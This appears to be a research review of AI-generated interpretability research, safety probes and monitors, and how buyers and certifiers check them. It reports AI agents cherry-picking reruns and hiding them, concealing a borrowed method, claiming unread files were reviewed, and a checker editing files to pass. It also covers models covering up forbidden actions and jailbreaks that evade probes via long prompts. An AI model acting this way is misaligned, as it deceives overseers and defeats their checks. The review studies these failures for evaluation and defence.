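The paper reports average failure rates of 27.3% for consistency and 60% for execution quality. These are percentages of checks, not studies. The percentages of projects with at least one failure are higher: 80% failed at least one check of coherence, the category that includes consistency, and over 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility. For example, a project that faced five independent checks, with a 27.3% chance of failing each, would have an 80% chance of failing at least one.

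However, the five consistency checks varied in seriousness. The first four counts in the table come from failure rates in the paper, and the last follows from the 27.3% average.

| Consistency problem | Projects, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No error bars or significance test for key results | 24 |
| Code doesn't carry out the whole plan | 7 |
| Choices or conclusions not justified | 7 |
| Effect too small to support the conclusion | 2 |
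| Conclusions don't match the recorded results | 1 |

The only project in the last row is the one with the −4.2% circuit, so conclusions rarely contradicted results outright. Missing error bars account for more than half of the failures. All 20 agent-run projects lacked error bars, as did four of the ten human ones.

The 60% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes repeated code and errors such as mismatched array sizes, which the agents often fixed a few steps later. Human researchers passed about 79% of all checks, compared with 75 to 76% for the agents. One human repository had no code for two of the experiments described in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

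The study shows that agents can produce unsupported interpretability findings, but it can't show how many published papers contain them, because the agents' projects were made for the test. The agents date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Fishing for a good run

Later models overstated their work too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no improvement.

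Both agents reported better results than these. They reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out.

Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look effective because training is partly random. If the method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. The same trick would work for a probe or an SAE, and a reader who sees only the best run can't detect it.

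In the same experiment, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training. It never mentioned that its work was based on an existing method, even though it had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation. Owen and Bye conclude that a human would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using the agent.

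A larger test had a similar result. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and several US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers. Neither this test nor Epoch AI's was about interpretability, but there is no obvious reason an agent would be more candid in that field.

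### Citations to papers that don't exist

Invented citations are easier to count than unsupported conclusions. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology. Software compared cited titles with databases and flagged 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious citation. The researchers then checked these by hand. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports an analysis of papers accepted at NeurIPS.

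| Venue | Papers | With an invented citation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.3% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.6% |
| EMNLP 2025 alone | 4,167 | 154 | 3.7% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5,290 | at least 53 | 1.0% |

The rows for the language conferences are also lower bounds, because the search covered only citations that mentioned those conferences or the preprint server arXiv. The methods for NeurIPS and EMNLP differ, so the table doesn't show that NeurIPS has less of a problem. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is more reliable, because Sakai and colleagues used the same method for both years.

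At EMNLP 2025, interpretability had a fairly large number of papers with suspicious citations, but a lower proportion than several other areas, including safety and alignment. Sakai and colleagues suggest that new areas have trouble finding qualified reviewers. Reviewers in any area could easily miss the problem, since most of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious citations among dozens of ordinary ones. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, reviewers gave 8 out of 10 to some ICLR submissions with invented citations.

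An invented citation doesn't prove that a paper's own result is false or that an AI wrote the paper. Google Scholar listed a 2024 paper on a "distraction-based" method of jailbreaking language models, with three authors and a conference. Sakai and colleagues found no such paper, but other papers cite it. An author could have copied the entry in good faith, although anyone who tried to read the paper would have noticed that it was missing.

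### Why arXiv limited submissions

Many interpretability papers first appear on arXiv, which is struggling with the number of papers it receives. On 1 October 2026 it limited every author to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Boboris (2026) gives arXiv's reasons in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. People used to be able to write papers only so fast, and volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few authors who far exceeded that limit. AI tools have removed it. Submissions doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026 and generated almost 9,000 support tickets that month. The policy is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

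arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards, but many new submissions don't qualify. Gault (2026) quotes its complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small group of authors takes up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. Since May, authors also risk a one-year suspension for submitting unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) reports that this requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

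The biologist Prachee Avasthi objects that the limit ties the pace of science to volunteers' available time. Avasthi (2026) also points out that rejected submissions count towards the total. The objection has some force for interpretability, because a useful replication may well be thin and narrow, such as a test of one probe on one more model. The limit also does nothing about accuracy, since an author can still post two unsupported findings a month. A paper that described a −4.2% circuit as a success would contain no leftover notes or invented references to expose the error.

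### Wrong credit, and the route into products

Real papers can also be cited with the wrong details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, found a citation that had a real title and the correct venue but got every author wrong. In AI safety, database entries for a real OpenAI paper on safe exploration omitted its first author, Alex Ray, or gave the wrong arXiv number. Sakai and colleagues report that the wrong number has spread to hundreds of later citations.

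At least one misattributed finding has entered interpretability research. Lin and Liu's audit credited GPT-2 with features that came from a one-layer model, so a reader could conclude that the result covered a larger and better-known model than it did. A result's meaning can also change when the citation is correct, as happened in the headlines about Cammarata's essay.

None of these studies reports an AI-written or misattributed interpretability finding on a vendor's page, in a white paper or in a procurement document. This route into products is possible, though, because an employee could easily introduce an error by copying a reference from a database into a white paper.

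AI-generated findings can also reach customers without being published. The agent in Goodfire's Silico experiments on a customer's own model, so the customer may receive findings that no outside researcher has seen. Bai and colleagues ran their research agents with Scribe, an open Goodfire tool that lets agents work in notebooks. Silico's underlying models and safeguards may be quite different, so it may not make the same mistakes as those agents. But customers should still ask for error bars and a comparison with random parts of the model, which would have exposed several of the failures in the study.

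### Agents that check the work

AI also makes checking much faster. Human experts took an average of 3.35 hours to evaluate each human-written repository that Bai and colleagues studied, while the automated checker took about an hour. The checker found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, along with 51 that they had missed. In one project, the experts criticised an agent for switching to another model without a reason. The checker found from the code that the switch happened only when the original model failed to load.

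The experts still found 20 problems that the checker missed. In one, an agent reported a neuron's average effect across several tasks, but the number came from a single translation task.

The checker and the experts agreed on more than 80% of the answers, but two reviewers who each passed three-quarters of the checks at random would agree about 63% of the time. The three experts also co-wrote the paper. Some of the disagreement was only about whether repeated code counts as a fault. Running the code clearly helped. Agreement fell to about 45% when the checker could only read, partly because it then gave too many projects failing marks.

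Automated checkers are improving quickly in other fields. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well they find errors in public policy studies. The best models found about 30% of the errors 18 months earlier, about five in six by February 2026, and 99% in July. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error and doesn't account for false alarms.

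Checkers can also overstate their own work. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user. These undisclosed incomplete reviews, roughly half of the total, missed planted defects almost twice as often as reviews that covered every file. In early runs of MechEvalAgent, the checker sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

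A company can easily log which files an agent opened, so it can verify that part of a review without trusting the agent's report. It is harder to tell whether the checks were demanding enough. For instance, MechEvalAgent's test of whether a finding carries over to a new model requires only one example that works.

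## Do developers change their tools when the evidence turns against them?

Some developers do, at least when they need the tool themselves. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after they performed worse than plain probes. It then found that plain probes failed on very long prompts, and redesigned the probes. Goodfire, whose first product relied on SAE features, now acknowledges that plain probes sometimes detect things better. Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction, though it mainly attributes this to new needs rather than failed methods.

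### DeepMind tests its own SAEs

DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs and released a large public collection of them, GemmaScope. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They expected SAEs to do well on prompts unlike the training data, because a probe limited to a few readable features should be less able to learn accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activations.

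The team trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for synonyms of its key words, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting dangerous words.

An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes combining about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The gap arose partly because the SAEs discarded relevant information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations lost about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

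The test was a little unfair to SAEs. The researchers had used SAE features to clean the data, and through one of them found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Without that cleaning, the ordinary probe would presumably have learned this shortcut. The task was also too easy to show an advantage for SAEs, because a score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. Smith and colleagues had said that coming close to the baseline would be a good sign, but the SAEs didn't do so consistently.

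DeepMind's team called the result disheartening but not enough by itself to change course. It was persuaded by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failing other tests too, including one by Kantamneni and colleagues. That test wasn't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both studies. The team put fundamental SAE research on hold but kept using SAEs to explore data. This seems about right, since the evidence was much stronger against SAEs as detectors than against SAEs in general.

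In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would work on safety problems where it could measure progress. They recommended that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and design new ones only after those fail. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises tests, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

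*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods have to beat methods without their overhead, so the research that survives is whatever won the comparison, even if it explained nothing. A reader of the DeepMind post added that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics. These are good reasons for some researchers to ignore the advice, but they don't give a customer much reason to buy a detector that performs worse than a simpler one.

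### When the simple probe failed

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A plain linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 70% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. These are miss rates at a fixed threshold on a different task, so they don't contradict the AUROC of 0.999. But if a developer had shipped the plain probe because of that AUROC, attackers could almost always have evaded it by placing the attack in a very long prompt.

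Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. If ten consecutive tokens in a million-token prompt ask for an attack and score 6 each, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.00006. Using the highest single score gives 6, but then one stray token scoring 6 in a harmless prompt also sets off the alarm. DeepMind's selected probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. With equal weights, the attack still scores 6, while the stray token scores only 0.6.

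| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks disguised in a story, missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% | 21.9% |
| Selected probe, best run of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

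DeepMind could also have fixed the problem by training on long prompts. A probe trained that way had a weighted error of 2.4%, but training cost 22 times as much.

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms annoy paying users. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts, or 7,000 in a million. DeepMind therefore recommends letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the two together had a lower error than either alone, but the error bars overlap and the researchers chose that operating point using the test data.

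Kramár and colleagues overstate one result in this otherwise careful paper. They write that one of their probes "outperforms all LLMs", but their own table gives it an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Elsewhere they call the performance "comparable", which fits the numbers better. They openly acknowledge the larger weakness, that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

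DeepMind reports that the findings informed probes now running in Gemini. The published rates come from test sets, so they don't show how many attacks the deployed probes catch.

### Goodfire's detector for Rakuten

Goodfire's best-known deployment is a personal-data detector at Rakuten. Mark Bissell and Myra Deng of Goodfire discussed it in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast. The detector marks personal data token by token while a model is in use, so that Rakuten doesn't send private information to outside providers. It has to work in both English and Japanese.

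Goodfire couldn't train on real customers' personal data, so it used synthetic examples. This protects privacy, but the probe's training data then differs from the messages it will see in use. Synthetic messages tend to be tidy, while real customers misspell street names, leave out half an address or mix two languages in a sentence. A probe trained on tidy examples could easily miss personal data written this way.

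Scoring by token can also make such a detector look better than it is. If it catches 95% of the tokens in personal data and its misses are independent, it will catch all of a ten-token address only about 60% of the time and let part of it through the other 40%. Rakuten would need to know how often the detector catches a whole item in real messages, and only Rakuten can measure that.

According to the show notes, SAE features also sometimes did worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. This is the vendor's account and doesn't establish which method Rakuten uses. Still, it is more believable than most vendor claims because it counts against Goodfire's Ember. It also agrees with the outside tests. Goodfire's later agent monitors use plain probes, so the company appears to have acted on what it learned.

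### Anthropic's readable explanations

Anthropic's newer method describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a short description of one activation vector, and the reconstructor tries to recover the vector from that description alone. The verbaliser gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. After training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

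This reward doesn't require the description to be true. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "it is raining" when it received the activation (5, 2), and the reconstructor had learned to turn that phrase back into (5, 2). The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was meaningless. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a text. The descriptions are readable and sound like accounts of thinking partly because the verbaliser learned to imitate the style of those summaries.

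Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions relied on a private code by rewording them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. But the descriptions also made false statements about the input at a substantial rate, and training didn't reduce it. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Researchers can catch this error by reading the passage, but they can't check the statements auditors want, about what the model believes, in the same way.

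The paper recommends looking for repeated themes and treating individual claims with scepticism. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which suggests something much closer to a translation.

### Checking the explanations in an audit

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and looked for other evidence before accepting what the descriptions suggested.

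Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English with untranslated answers, and then found such data. This strongly supports their guess because the search could have found nothing, though only retraining without the data would prove the cause.

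In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active before the tool ran, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the moment of the wrong report, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive. The graph supports the account of the arithmetic but provides little evidence about intent.

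It is harder to check whether a model privately suspects it is being tested, because nobody can observe the right answer. The researchers instead changed things that should raise or lower suspicion. The descriptions mentioned a test more often when the researchers steered the model towards that idea, and equally or less often when they made the prompts more realistic. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10 evaluations, the model never voiced any suspicion.

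The 5% cutoff is weakly supported, however, because it rests on 2 false alarms in 50 ordinary coding transcripts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long transcript. They reasonably use the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model is suspicious.

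Anthropic also had AI agents look for a hidden goal that it had trained into an older model. Agents with the new method could find the root cause without access to the training data, and SAEs didn't reliably help. But when the agents could search just the early training data, which included the planted documents, ordinary search did well and the new method added nothing. The team had also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model. The change was sensible because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favoured the method under test.

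The method takes too much compute to replace a probe in a live monitor. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, so running it on even one transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. It is better suited to suggesting ideas that investigators then test in other ways.

### Anthropic's new priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work. More of its research is now meant to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

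One reason is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to monitor them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to such behaviour, and they may not be able to learn this from the transcript.

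DeepMind's team changed course largely because SAEs kept performing worse than simpler methods, while Lindsey emphasises that models have become more capable and the need more urgent. Anthropic also had negative evidence, since SAEs helped its own auditing agents little, but the announcement is weak evidence that those results drove the change.

### Why these teams noticed, and who else could check

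DeepMind and Goodfire each had a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, such as stopping requests for cyberattacks or keeping addresses private. Both compared their preferred method with a simple one. Errors would also have had serious consequences, because a bad probe would block Gemini's users or leak the data of Rakuten's customers. A team that only has to publish a readable feature faces none of these pressures. Anthropic had real tasks too, and a wrong diagnosis could have sent its engineers to fix the wrong training data, but its baselines were weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a probe or a direct question to the model might also detect suspicion of a test, and nobody yet knows whether their more expensive method does better.

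These cases can't show how common such changes are, because a developer that ignored bad results would be unlikely to write about it. Changing methods is also easier for DeepMind, which doesn't sell SAEs, than for a start-up with a single product.

Outsiders can repeat much of DeepMind's SAE study, because Gemma 2 9B, the GemmaScope SAEs and most of the prompts are public. They can't test the Gemini probes without access to Gemini's activations, although DeepMind also tried its probe designs on open models and data.

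Another developer, Reflection AI, has since built a similar probe for its own model, Beam, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The team compared several designs, including the kind of attention probe that DeepMind studied, and chose one that updates a running memory at each token. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor based on Kimi K3 that read the text. This result makes DeepMind's general approach more credible, but the developer was again testing its own probe, and the test did not measure the error rates of the probe in Gemini.

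Anthropic released code and trained versions of its method for open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also offer a public demo on the website Neuronpedia, with a warning that explanations may be wrong. Chalnev independently developed a very similar design. Outsiders can therefore study the method, but not the Opus 4.6 audit, which relied on private activations and training data.

In one of the paper's smaller experiments, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a line in its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even one. They then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty and turned the edits into a steering direction, which produced more odd numbers. In an appendix, they report that the original behaviour doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

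## What do buyers and auditors check?

Before signing a contract, a customer can demand test results, try the product on its own traffic, or walk away, which gives it leverage that outside researchers lack. But questionnaires and certificates mostly cover how a vendor runs its business. None of the main certificates requires anyone to measure how often a monitor catches what it should, and few customers see enough attacks to measure this themselves.

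### From claim to contract

Before buying security software, a company typically sends the vendor a questionnaire, looks at the vendor's certificates and perhaps runs a trial. The buyer's insurer may also have questions. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), illustrates what such a review covers. The full text is in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. For agent developers choosing a supplier for the underlying model, the standard suggests assessing data handling, privacy, security and compliance, then reviewing certificates and contacting references. The suggested criteria don't include how well the supplier's product works.

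There is little evidence about what buyers check. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, investors now require evidence of assurance (checking and demonstrating that an AI system is trustworthy), insurers take it into account, and procurement teams are starting to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. But this is a trade association's impression of the market, and evidence of good governance needn't include any tests of the product. No published survey appears to cover whether customers measured a monitor's error rates before buying it.

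Public bodies disclose more about their purchasing, but they also seem to focus on procedures. The UK government planned to build a self-assessment tool into its procurement rules, and the law firm Pinsent Masons describes the tool as a baseline of good organisational practice. New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State New York (2026). The city therefore probably doesn't know the tools' false-positive rates.

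### What the certificates cover

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser compares the schemes a buyer is most likely to come across.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who is behind it | Must anyone measure a catch rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A service company's general controls | The US accountants' institute | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Accredited certification bodies | No |
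| AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance on managing AI risks, with no certificate | NIST, the US standards institute | No, the guidance is voluntary |
| AIUC-1 | The controls and behaviour of AI agents | AIUC, a start-up | No, measuring a filter's errors is optional |

A vendor could manage its AI well enough to meet ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a probe that works in English but fails in French. NIST has also drafted guidance on the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, but companies get no certificate for following it.

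AIUC-1 comes closest to testing a product. It requires outside experts to test agents at least every three months for problems such as harmful answers, hallucinations and unauthorised actions. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* puts the number of test scenarios at over 5,000. That would be enough to measure a monitor's catch rate, but the scenarios test the agent rather than the monitor watching it. Suppose a tester tries to trick an agent into emailing out a customer list. If the agent refuses, it passes and the monitor has nothing to catch, so a well-behaved agent could pass thousands of these tests without showing whether its monitor works.

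The published requirements also don't set a pass mark. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists what the test report must include: the risks tested, the method, the findings, and a record of improvements with deadlines. A product that did badly could meet these requirements if its maker had a plan to fix it. AIUC may apply stricter thresholds when deciding whether to issue a certificate. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, AIUC's co-founder and an auditor argue that a vendor either passes thousands of adversarial scans or doesn't. A buyer should ask what counted as passing.

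An untested monitor could gain credibility through certification. AIUC-1 requires companies to have a way to detect attacks on their agents. A company could install an interpretability monitor to do this, and the auditor could confirm that it was running and that someone reviewed its alerts every quarter. Under the standard, checking a filter's false positives and false negatives is optional, so the company could be certified partly on the basis of a detector whose error rates nobody had measured. No such case is documented, but the published text would allow it.

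AIUC acknowledged these limits when it told the Financial Stability Board that certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use of AI is properly set up and controlled. The marketing is less careful. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says the certificate helps companies show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". For the certification, BSI itself audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

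### Who pays the tester?

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it also helps vendors fix gaps before the tests. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Vendors also choose their own auditors, so an auditor known to be strict may lose business.

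AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a real incentive, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than the insurers at Lloyd's of London. It also works only for losses that somebody notices and claims for. If a monitor misses an agent that fakes its test results, there may never be a claim.

### Official plans mostly stop short of the product

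The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says the quality of services in the country's £1 billion assurance market is "currently unclear". It cites a report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. None of the organisations that issue certificates of competence in AI assurance is accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

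The UK government considered certifying the people who do assurance, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It decided to start with the people, and asked a new consortium to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills that assurance work requires. Its roadmap did not cover certifying AI products. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how companies manage AI.

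There are decent reasons for this caution. The roadmap warns that certifying methods too early could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and the last few years of interpretability research support this concern. Certification can also be slow. It took six months to a year on average under an established scheme for cybersecurity products, so a certificate for a probe could easily describe a model the customer had already replaced.

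But regulators can set standards for accuracy. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, plans to use minimum standards of accuracy to assess technology that detects harmful online content. Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy* describes what applicants would have to submit, including the kinds of harm their technology can detect and the data it can process. A similar scheme could in principle cover agent monitors.

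A Singapore government case study shows what testing a product involves. Testers of a job-matching system paired invented candidates with real job listings and hid harmful instructions in some profiles. They also duplicated profiles, changing only details such as race, gender or language, to see whether the results changed. Guide Labs' claim about hiring needed a test like this.

### What happened when New York required audits

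In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year, and must post a summary of the results. These audits aren't about detecting misbehaviour, but they show what can happen when a law requires an audit and leaves most of the details to the companies involved.

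For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily enough. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves how heavily they rely on a tool. AIUC-1 has a similar gap. It doesn't define "AI agent", and Zeltser points out that vendors choose which agent to certify.

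Many of the audits that employers did publish were weak. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of them. Some used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' scores, so they couldn't show anything about the tool. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company could post an audit that contained no data on its own applicants.

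The most common problem was missing data. An audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. The audit would report the same 0.9 if another 50 applicants hadn't stated their sex. If those 50 were all women the tool rejected, it selected 45 of 150 women, and the ratio is really 0.6. If they were all women it selected, women's selection rate was about 1.27 times men's.

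Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In 70% of those audits, the ratio could have been below 0.8. They concede that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

One auditor graded tools on whether they "passed" standards, sometimes with demographic data missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no failing grade among this auditor's published audits. The tools may have been good, the grading may have been lenient, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. A buyer who sees only a vendor's published successes faces the same uncertainty.

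Official checking was poor too. The state comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. City reviewers hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The state auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the right department.

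The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department responsible now has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and is likely to be more aggressive. These changes should help, but employers will still decide for themselves whether the law applies.

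### What an auditor can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law's rules also leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In practice, their choices are limited because most employers rent their hiring tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither employers nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's software or training data.

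Auditors of advanced models face a similar limit. According to the GPT-5 entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside testers had up to three weeks, and the most access any of them got was prompting versions of OpenAI's model without the usual safety filters or training. This helps testers find dangerous abilities, but it doesn't let them see the model's activations.

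*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors can scrutinise a system far better when they can examine its weights, activations and documentation as well as query it. This is especially true of interpretability claims. For example, if a vendor says it has found the direction that a model uses to decide whether to refuse, an auditor needs to edit the model's activations to test the claim, which isn't possible with only prompts and replies.

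An auditor can test a monitor's catch rate without seeing the model's activations, by running labelled sessions through the monitor and counting the alarms. Access to the internals would help explain the misses and design harder attacks, but a vendor can't use its model's secrecy as a reason to refuse the test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, recognises a type of outside assessment in which the assessor chooses the methods. This would suit monitors well, because a vendor's own test may have the same gaps as its training data.

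### Why few customers can confirm a 93% catch rate

Suppose a customer wants to check a claim like the one for Goodfire's agent monitor, a catch rate of 93%, to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of bad cases needed is

1.96² × 0.93 × 0.07 / 0.03² ≈ 278.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, 0.93 and 0.07 are the shares caught and missed, and 0.03 is the margin of error. The number of harmless sessions doesn't affect this calculation.

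Few companies know of 278 attacks by AI agents. To find that many in its own traffic, a customer would have to search without relying on the monitor, because the monitor's results leave out the attacks it misses. The table assumes that a person takes five minutes to read a session and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Share of malicious sessions | Sessions to read | Years of work for one person |
|---|---|---|
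| 1 in 100 | 27,800 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 278,000 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,780,000 | 116 |

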